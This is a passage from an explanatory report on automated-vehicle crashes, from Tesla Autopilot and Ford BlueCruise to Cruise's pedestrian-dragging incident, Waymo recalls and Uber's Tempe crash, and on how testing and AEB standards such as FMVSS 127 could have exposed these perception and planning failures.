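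In a statement that the NTSB quotes from another investigation, Tesla defended the lack of enforcement by arguing that operational design domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The company said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take control.

The NTSB accepted that drivers are responsible for monitoring the road but disputed that manufacturers can rely on them to do it. In both crashes, it identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It found that the system's design contributed to the Williston crash because it let the driver disengage for long periods and use the automation against the manufacturer's guidance. For Delray Beach,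 it went further and cited Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits. The board had asked for such a method after Williston, but NHTSA replied that it had no current plans for one and would act if it found a defect trend.

Both agencies say that the car was not designed to recognise a crossing truck and did not recognise one. They differ over whether that gap is acceptable when a human is supposed to fill it, and the Delray Beach crash raises a problem for the position NHTSA took in 2017. Tesla had tightened its hands-off warnings after the Williston crash, and NHTSA cited the change when it closed the case. A very similar crash still happened at Delray Beach, on a very similar kind of road. At 69 mph, the car would have given its first warning only after about 25 seconds without hands on the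 wheel, or some 770 metres. Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds, so the warning had no chance to work.

A single repeat of the crash weakens the claim that the safeguards had dealt with the foreseeable misuse, though it isn't enough to estimate how often such crashes happen. NHTSA had written in 2017 that distractions of more than seven seconds were uncommon but foreseeable.

### Stopped vehicles

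These systems were not meant to handle crossing trucks, but AEB is supposed to prevent rear-end collisions, including those with stopped vehicles. Yet in January 2018 a Tesla with its driver-assistance systems in use hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. Two months later, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crash attenuator, the cushion that protects traffic from the end of a barrier, in Mountain View. The NTSB investigated both crashes and considered them together with the Williston and Delray Beach crashes in its Mountain View report.

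Much better evidence about detection comes from one of two Ford crashes in 2024. Both involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks where they are looking. On 24 February, in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at about 72 mph and pushed it into a Toyota Prius that had apparently broken down. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died.

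In San Antonio, the module that should have saved the sensor detections recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. Data from other modules show that AEB was switched on but that the car never requested it, so the NTSB concluded that the system had detected no hazard. In Philadelphia, the module that saves sensor detections worked, and it logged the nearest vehicle in the car's path five times a second. Each entry included a confidence score from 0 to 5, and AEB required a score of 5.

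| Seconds before impact | Vehicle logged ahead | Confidence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead | 0 | None |
| 0 | Stationary, at the point of impact | 0 | Collision warning requested within the last 0.2 seconds |

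The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the two stopped cars, and the stationary one was the Elantra. The camera system never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks the radar picked up the Elantra at 0.4 seconds. It also thinks the software may not have treated radar alone as enough to justify emergency braking.

By then, that caution hardly affected the outcome. At 72 mph, full braking at 1 g for 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed by less than 9 mph, or about 7 mph allowing for a realistic delay while the brakes build up pressure. The preceding second mattered more, because the log shows no vehicle then, although the Elantra was between 50 and 20 metres away. A still image saved one second before impact shows the car clearly enough that investigators could see its centre brake light was off.

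The data do not explain the gap. The software may have filtered out a stationary radar return earlier in the chain, or the camera may have needed more light or more time. The Genesis may also have blocked the view of the Elantra until late. Investigators could not tell when the Genesis changed lanes, because the module saved only the last two seconds before the crash. Two seconds was barely enough time to stop. Braking from 72 mph at 1 g, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up, the Ford needed about 56 metres, so it had to start braking about 1.7 seconds before impact. The log still showed the Genesis at 1.8 seconds, just before that point.

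Ford told the board that it does not expect current radar-camera systems to identify a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. Its owner's manual, however, stated that AEB could detect stationary vehicles and worked up to the car's maximum speed, though darkness could impair it. The test programmes of the time did not settle whether AEB worked at highway speed, because even the fastest, in Europe, approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 50 mph. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require AEB to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to activate at up to 90 mph.

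The NTSB used the San Antonio crash to illustrate how much a car that meets the standard might reduce the severity of an impact. A car that can only just stop from 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) from the obstacle. A car travelling at 74 mph that braked equally hard from the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. The board cites research in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph. The standard does not specify how much speed a car must lose when it is travelling faster than 62 mph, so this is an estimate of what a compliant car might do.

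The Ford crashes also show the limits of restricting which roads a system can use. Both happened on interstates, which have no cross traffic, and Ford had mapped and approved the San Antonio stretch for BlueCruise. Keeping a system to such roads avoids trucks pulling out of farm entrances, but cars can still break down and stop there. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise was holding about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB concluded that at the posted limit the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

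Human supervision failed in both crashes. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds of the last five before the crash and otherwise at the central screen, yet the monitoring system rated him attentive. In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windshield, but an image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her face. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. It gave her impairment and distraction as the probable cause, and listed her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed management with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

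The NTSB recommended federal performance standards, mandatory recording of crash data and better driver monitoring. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

### Key Largo and the Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Ta Nea, *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla*, 2026).

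In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a pedestrian's death. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which cites the news site Electrek. The verdict is a different kind of judgement from an NTSB finding, and federal law bars the board's crash reports from being used as evidence in damages suits.

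The verdict assigned Tesla part of the fault, but that does not by itself establish what the car detected. Tesla could be partly responsible because the software missed the Tahoe, because it detected the Tahoe but did not brake, or because Autopilot should not have been available on that road. Only the first of these is a perception failure. If the car detected the Tahoe but did not brake, the crash would resemble the last 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash more than the Williston crash, and better detection would not have helped.

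The case remains in dispute. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict, Ta Nea reported in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. In September, Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo had defended the verdict, arguing that the jury heard enough evidence that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash. In November, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported Tesla's response that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision.

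## What do crashes of driverless taxis add?

In all the crashes described so far, someone in the driver's seat could have braked. A driverless taxi has no driver to compensate when the software misses an object, so its crashes show how the software performs on its own. The best documented of these crashes happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

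Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's analysis with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise reviewing the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. Their account is far more detailed than anything published about the Tesla crashes. But Cruise supplied all the data, and large parts of the published version are blacked out, including most of the description of how the perception software worked.

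### A collision in the next lane

At about 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. On the far side of the intersection, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

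In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged the timelines from the two published reports. The table combines his timeline with Exponent's, and its times start when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Speed of the Cruise car | Event | What the software did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −38.3 | | She walks towards the intersection | Detected her by lidar and labelled her a pedestrian |
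| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | She enters the far crosswalk | Predicted 0.2 seconds later that she would cross its lane |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the car's lane | Continued to accelerate |
| −4.8 | | She and the Nissan are on converging paths | Predicted both paths but did not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Still tracked her and expected her to stay out of its lane |
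| −2.0 | | The Nissan carries her on its bonnet and roof | Lost her track, then detected her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) ahead | Did not brake |
| −0.3 | | | Labelled her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | | Commanded braking and steering because the space ahead was occupied |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her | Registered a side collision |
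| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops | |
| 1.83 | | The car moves off with her underneath | Began to pull over |
| 5.8 | | | Detected a wheel-speed mismatch and began to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good | |

Cruise's perception software worked well until the Nissan hit the woman. It had correctly labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her continuously for more than 35 seconds, whereas Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. The weakness was in how Cruise's software used its forecasts. It compared each road user's predicted path with the car's own planned path, but not the Nissan's path with the pedestrian's. It therefore did not use information that would have let it foresee the first collision nearly two seconds before it happened.

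Perception failed only after that collision. The woman was in contact with the Nissan for about 1.7 seconds, first on its bonnet and then tumbling over its roof. The visible parts of Exponent's analysis do not explain why the tracker lost her. Plausibly, the tracker could no longer distinguish her from the car, or it predicted that she would keep moving like a pedestrian.

Koopman describes the result as "forgetting" a pedestrian, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) uses the same word. A person whom a car has just hit a few feet away must still be nearby, even if no sensor can detect her. Software could continue to treat her as nearby and slow the car until it detects her again, but Cruise's software apparently had no such rule.

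The car eventually reacted without identifying what was in front of it. It detected that something occupied the road ahead and treated the unknown object as a possible vulnerable road user. This design was more cautious than Uber's, which treated unknown objects as stationary. But the braking command came about half a second after the pedestrian landed, and the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the car "braked aggressively", which is true only of the braking after impact. By Koopman's reading of the acceleration graph, deceleration did not exceed 0.5 g until then.

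### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. Koopman relies on this figure to argue that stopping in time was physically possible. But the pedestrian landed in the car's lane at that same moment, so the software would have had no time to recognise her there before braking. To avoid hitting her, the car would have had to react to events in the next lane before she reached its own.

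The car had time to stop. Based on the recorded speeds, it travelled about 23 metres between the Nissan's collision and its own. Exponent puts the braking time at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, which means a braking distance of about 4.5 metres at 17.6 mph. If the software had commanded full braking when the Nissan hit her, the car would have stopped roughly 17 metres short, even with a 0.2-second brake delay.

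This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own summary, in which the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The blacked-out pages may contain a reason, but the published numbers don't support the statement.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, plus time to brake, for a total of more than the 2.9 seconds available. But adding the times overstates the difficulty, as in the NTSB's estimate for Tempe. A calculation based on distance shows that a driver who saw the Nissan hit her and reacted within about 2.2 seconds would have stopped in time. Many drivers would react more slowly, and Exponent points out that glare or the windscreen pillar might have hidden the first collision from some.

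Earlier braking could also have made the impact less severe. Exponent accepted this but did not calculate the difference. If the car had commanded full braking a quarter of a second after she landed, it would have hit her at roughly 12 mph instead of 18.6 mph, assuming the same braking performance.

Koopman also objects that the car accelerated by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds in which the pedestrian was walking through its lane. It did so because its prediction model predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that accelerating towards a pedestrian leaves less time to react to surprises, and he quotes a California rule that requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

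### Why the car drove on with her underneath

After a collision, Cruise's software had several possible responses, including an emergency stop, where the car stayed in place, and an "outermost lane stop", where it pulled over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car, and how severe it seemed.

The missing pedestrian label made no difference here, because the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable road user. The error was in the location of the impact, which the software inferred from the object tracks just before it. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was visible, bent out towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the car. The software therefore registered a side collision, which triggered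 a milder response than a frontal one would have.

The second error was in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so by its own criteria it did not need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. Exponent names the side-collision error as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the side-collision error.

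The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph. A left-side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body's resistance disrupted the wheels' traction, causing a mismatch in wheel rotation. The software treated this as a mechanical malfunction and stopped the car, but never recognised that a person was underneath. Without that mismatch, according to the law firm's report, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

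The lack of a driver mattered most at this point. Exponent states that an attentive human would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote assistants could see and hear what the car recorded, but they connected when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and suspects that complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to design the car to clear the road quickly.

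Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. It estimated that a similar error could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise said that the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the updated software. The company ran extensive simulations during its review, but the recall report contains no results that an outsider could check. The update changed only how the car responds after a collision, so it would not have helped the car anticipate the first impact.

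Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman classes the problems as functional insufficiencies, a term from the safety standard ISO 21448. The system worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for the situation.

### Three Waymo recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has filed several recalls after its cars hit things. These filings are much weaker evidence than Exponent's analysis because Waymo describes each defect in a paragraph or two and gives no second-by-second record.

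On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup after wrongly predicting its motion. A tow truck in the shared turn lane in the middle of the road was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle that put part of it in the lane to the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and the second Waymo car hit the pickup several minutes later. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

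Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The wheels of its rearmost axle were turned, so the pickup kept travelling at an angle instead of falling into line behind the tow truck. In a public account, Waymo (2024) called this a "persistent orientation mismatch". The software had detected the pickup, since it was predicting the pickup's motion. It may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck and clear the lane, but Waymo does not give the predicted path.

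The second collision makes a chance sensor glitch an unlikely cause, because two cars running the same software made the same mistake with the same unusual object. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles.

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score". The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

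Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs some such estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects like plastic bags. Here the software detected the pole but scored it as nearly harmless. This was still a perception failure, because the perception system produced the score. As in the Cruise crash, a shortcoming in the map removed a second chance to avoid the error. Waymo changed both the software and the map in 672 vehicles.

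NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more from between February and December 2024. None caused an injury. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo blames either "the manner in which the object was detected" or how the system responded to the detection. That wording covers both a chain that the cameras and lidar barely registered and a gate that the car detected but drove into anyway. The sixteen collisions may not all have had the same cause, so they can't be assigned to a single category.

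Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. Waymo finished installing the improved software in December. It claimed that the update made such collisions much less likely, but did not claim to have eliminated them.

### Water, road works and a hidden police officer

The filings from 2026 concern larger features of the road than poles and chains. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but gave the hazard too little weight, slowing down and driving on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles with this behaviour.

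Waymo's failures at freeway road works may have involved planning as well as perception. In six incidents in April, its cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given priority to avoiding other hazards, or done both. The first is a perception failure and the second is a planning failure. Waymo is more definite about the April incidents, saying that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. The report mentions no collision in either group.

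In November 2026 Waymo recalled software after a crash that resembles the San Francisco case in which a car lost track of a pedestrian. The crash happened at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop, that cross-traffic then blocked its view of him, and that it rolled forward into a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site, so these details need more caution than Waymo's own filings. If they are right, the car did not retain the officer's instruction once it lost sight of him. It is not clear whether the perception system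 lost track of the officer or the planner discarded his instruction.

Other recent cases reveal less about perception. *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports a recall by Zoox, another robotaxi company. "Confused" could mean that smoke hides a real object or that it looks like a solid one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on too early, so a failure to detect the bus probably did not cause this. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations into a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.

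### Comparison with the earlier crashes

In the Florida truck crashes and the Philadelphia crash, the car's software never identified the obstacle as a usable object, or did so too late to make a difference. Most of the driverless taxis detected what they hit but, as in Tempe, made errors afterward in tracking the object, predicting its movement or deciding how much it mattered.

The closest link between the Cruise and Tempe crashes is that both cars' software lost a pedestrian's history. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's past positions each time it changed her label, and Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian when another car carried her away. These failures had different technical causes and needed different repairs. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, but that would not have helped Cruise's car, whose software needed to allow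 for a person it could no longer track.

Driverless taxis also failed on different kinds of object from driver-assistance systems. The driver-assistance crashes involved common objects, such as a truck crossing a highway or a car stopped in a lane, which manufacturers knew their systems handled badly. Some of the driverless failures involved rare events, such as a pickup being towed backwards at an angle or a pedestrian being thrown from one lane into another. Others involved gates, chains and road works, which aren't rare, so rare events don't explain all of the driverless failures.

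Driverless fleets also repeat mistakes quickly. Seven cars entered the same kind of closed lane on one day because they all ran the same software. But the company owns every car, so it can withdraw the whole fleet from a type of road at once. After the flood, Waymo stopped driving in places and at times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents in both April and May.

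Those restrictions protect people only while they remain in force. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, according to AutoSpies, Waymo cars had eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes. None caused a collision, but California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet. Waymo had updated the software for police hand signals by then, but The Straits Times reported that it was still working on a fix for closed lanes.

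## Would more testing have found these failures?

Uber's test cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times, so a lack of driving does not explain why the company missed the fault. But testing can also mean staging a chosen scenario, on a track with dummies or in a simulator, or using a program to search thousands of simulated variations for one in which the car fails. In road testing, the car meets whatever situations arise in traffic. Engineers choose the situation in a staged test, and in an automated search they set the limits within which the program selects variations.

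### Fifty thousand runs past the same spot

The car had passed the same stretch of North Mill Avenue about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on its first loop. If that lap was typical, Uber's 50,000 runs amount to nearly 20,000 hours of driving. The NTSB writes in its section on training that operators "routinely" encountered people crossing away from a crosswalk, but in its analysis that they did so "occasionally". Even one encounter in every hundred runs would have given Uber 500 of them.

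The hazard was therefore within the scope of road testing, but Uber seems to have lacked a rule for deciding that the car had failed. Its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. The car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them, so the collision record gave no sign that the software handled pedestrians badly. In 33 cases, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two, the Uber car hit something: a bent bollard in one case, and in the other a parked car, after the operator swerved away from oncoming traffic. In the other two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stationary car.

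That record was probably due in large part to pedestrians' caution. Most people who cross midblock wait for a gap, or stop when a car keeps coming. If the software wrongly predicts that such a person will stand still, the car can drive on without hitting them, and the error doesn't appear in a count of collisions. Elaine Herzberg walked in front of a car that had to slow down to avoid her, so the error led to a collision. This is an inference, because the NTSB published no record of how the software had handled earlier encounters.

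Operators could have reported such errors by tagging unusual system actions on a tablet, but their instructions made this unlikely. Uber expected them to take over only when a collision was imminent, not because of a system error or a misclassified object. An operator who saw the car pass a jaywalker without incident had little reason to note anything. Until autumn 2017, a second operator sat in the passenger seat and annotated such events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver.

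The recordings could still have exposed the fault without any collision. Each recording shows where the person went in the seconds after a forecast, so an engineer can check every forecast against the person's path. Uber could have required the software to predict every recorded midblock crossing early enough for the car to brake comfortably. The software would have failed whenever it did not hold the label "pedestrian" steadily, because no other label led it to expect a crossing. Uber regularly reviewed segments of its camera footage, but the NTSB describes no such requirement.

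Uber would have needed far more driving to show statistically that its car was safer than a human driver, but not to find a weakness in a common situation. Waymo's collisions with gates and chains show that driving more miles can work as a test, since they exposed a weakness without injuring anyone. But where the first failure can kill someone, a method that relies on collisions finds the weakness too late.

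### A scenario Uber had already staged

In the second week of their training, Uber's operators practised looking for people and anticipating danger on a closed course, where motorised dummies represented pedestrians, some on crosswalks and some jaywalking. Uber therefore had the track, the dummies and the scenario, but the NTSB does not mention a matching test that the software had to pass.

The car might have passed such a test if the dummy had empty hands and the software steadily recognised it as a pedestrian, because the software could then have predicted the crossing from the dummy's speed and direction. The bicycle is the most likely reason the labels kept changing in the real crash, although the published data cannot confirm this. A test with a bicycle was feasible. After the crash, the British firm Thatcham Research tested Volvo's own emergency braking by driving a standard 2017 Volvo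 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a track. The braking system avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly.

A test with a dummy stepping out from behind an obstruction would have exposed a different fault, the one-second delay in which the system suppressed its braking. But Uber had added that delay deliberately, so it would have learned nothing new from the result. The test would have met the scope and timing conditions but not the effect condition, unless someone had the authority to reject the design.

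No outside body had set such a test either. By 2017 the consumer programme Euro NCAP was testing ordinary cars with an adult dummy crossing the road. A Volvo S90 with the same generation of driver assistance as the XC90 avoided the dummy at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). When the NTSB reported in November 2019, NHTSA had still not proposed a test of whether an automated driving system (ADS) reached a minimum level of performance. Arizona required developers to file a written statement of compliance for driverless cars, but not for cars tested with an operator aboard.

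### What Uber's later simulation established

Uber later simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, using the recorded surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. According to the company, the new software detected Herzberg and classified her correctly at about 88 metres (290 feet), 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and avoided the collision.

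The distances are plausible. At 3.9 seconds the real car was 74 metres from the point of impact. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 32 metres to stop under Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared and its new, looser limit on how fast braking can build up. The simulated car had more than twice the distance it needed. It could have recognised the danger about two seconds later and still stopped.

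The perception part of this result may be better supported than simulation usually allows, because the new software labelled the pedestrian correctly before the simulated car braked. Once the simulated car brakes, its position differs from the real car's, and the recorded lidar and camera data no longer match it. Until then, Uber could have run the new software on exactly what the sensors had recorded. When the new software labelled her correctly, the old software was labelling her "other". The NTSB does not state whether Uber used the recorded data or generated artificial sensor data.

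A developer could test this scenario with tools it had within six months of the crash, but the team of early 2018 would not necessarily have written the test. The people who ran the simulation knew where the pedestrian had walked, what she was pushing and which assumptions had failed. The earlier team had built software that never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. If the same assumptions guided its choice of tests, the team would have left such crossings out of those too. Operators' reports of jaywalkers could have corrected both the software and the tests, had anyone turned the reports into a requirement.

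The simulation also covered only one crossing, and the published account gives no results for variations in the pedestrian's speed, clothing or angle. Testing whether software avoids one known collision does not measure false alarms, because software that braked hard for every unknown object beside the road would have passed too. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it stopped suppressing emergency braking, but by then its cars were limited to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the simulated crash began at 45 mph.

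### The test that every car failed

By 2011 the carmakers' consortium had already run a test for crossing trucks, and no system it tried had responded reliably. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the agency's inquiry into the Williston crash, quotes the conclusion, "Test Method Not Validated – Beyond Scope of CIB Project", where CIB means crash-imminent braking. A test that every product fails is unattractive for a rating scheme because it cannot rank them, but it is still informative about safety.

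The official programmes that followed covered only rear-end collisions. From the 2010 model year, NHTSA's consumer ratings included tests of collision warnings against a vehicle ahead that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. In March 2016, two months before Williston, NHTSA announced that 20 manufacturers had promised to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard on nearly all light vehicles by September 2022. It cited a 40 per cent reduction in rear-end crashes as the benefit.

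After the Williston crash, NHTSA confirmed in track tests that a Tesla and a Mercedes did not respond effectively to crossing traffic. It ran the tests with the driver in control, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both cruise control and lane-centring on. The agency published the result in January 2017. More than two years later, a Tesla Model 3 bought in December 2018 drove under a trailer at Delray Beach.

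Testing therefore met the conditions of scope and timing for the second crash, but it did not have the required effect. For the first crash, it did not quite meet even those two conditions, because the consortium had tested other cars. NHTSA took the result as confirmation that crossing traffic lay "outside the expected performance capabilities of the system" and closed the case. Because no rule required a car steering itself on a road with junctions to respond to crossing vehicles, the result counted as a limitation rather than a failure, and the manufacturer could leave the driver to deal with it.

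More mileage would have done little to reveal this failure, for much the same reason as in Tempe. The NTSB reports that 25,500 vehicles a day used that part of US 441, of which about 1,600 (6.4 per cent) were heavy trucks. The driver took the road to work every day. A car can pass thousands of trucks waiting at side roads without needing to brake for one, and its log will show only uneventful trips. Seven crashes had happened at or near the farm entrance between 2010 and 2014, five of them rear-end or angle collisions, so the road's crash record was a better warning of the danger than the car's driving log.

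### What the rules test now

The NTSB applied Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, a braking standard that NHTSA adopted in 2024, to the San Antonio crash. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the standard requires a car to avoid a "lead vehicle", meaning one that is ahead in the same lane and faces the same way, and to brake automatically for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. A trailer lying across the road is not a lead vehicle, so a car could meet every vehicle requirement in the standard and still drive under such a trailer.

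The pedestrian requirements come closer to the Tempe crash. They include darkness, and the Uber car was travelling at just under 45 mph. They also include someone crossing from behind an obstruction. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that NHTSA corrected an error in the description of that scenario in November 2024. A car that passes with a standard dummy might not recognise someone behind a loaded bicycle.

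| Programme | Vehicle ahead in the same lane | Vehicle crossing the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carmakers' consortium, 2007–2011 | Tests validated | Staged, but not validated |
| US consumer ratings of collision warnings, from model year 2010 | Stopped, slower or braking | Not tested |
| NHTSA's track tests after Williston | Both cars avoided most collisions | Neither car responded effectively |
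| FMVSS 127 | Avoidance required at up to 62 mph | Not tested |
| Euro NCAP, from 2023 | Tested | Tested, with a target shaped like a car |

Euro NCAP added a test of turning across the path of an oncoming car in 2020 and a test with a car crossing straight ahead in 2023. Both use a car-shaped target at typical town speeds. They would reveal a system that ignores crossing traffic altogether, as Tesla's did in 2016. They are weaker evidence of whether a system would brake for the side of a trailer at 70 mph, because a trailer has a different shape and open space beneath it, and the car has to start braking from much further away. A poor rating also doesn't stop a manufacturer from selling the car.

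A federal standard bars the sale of cars that don't comply, which is partly why the US standard for automatic emergency braking is still in dispute. The industry's trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February of that year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that cars unable to comply would be "prohibited from sale", and incorrectly reports the new dates as settled. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the same impression, but the text describes a proposed rule open for 60 days of public comment.

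NHTSA's reason for the delay is that AEB had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. The two fatal Ford crashes in 2024 happened in those conditions. The agency thinks engineers need more time, and it is also asking for data on needless braking, which can also cause crashes. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Both sides accept that the tests find real weaknesses, but they disagree about how soon a failed test should keep a car off the market.

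All of this concerns AEB. There is still no federal performance test for robotaxi driving software, and NHTSA is only preparing to ask the public how one should work.

### Letting a program look for failures

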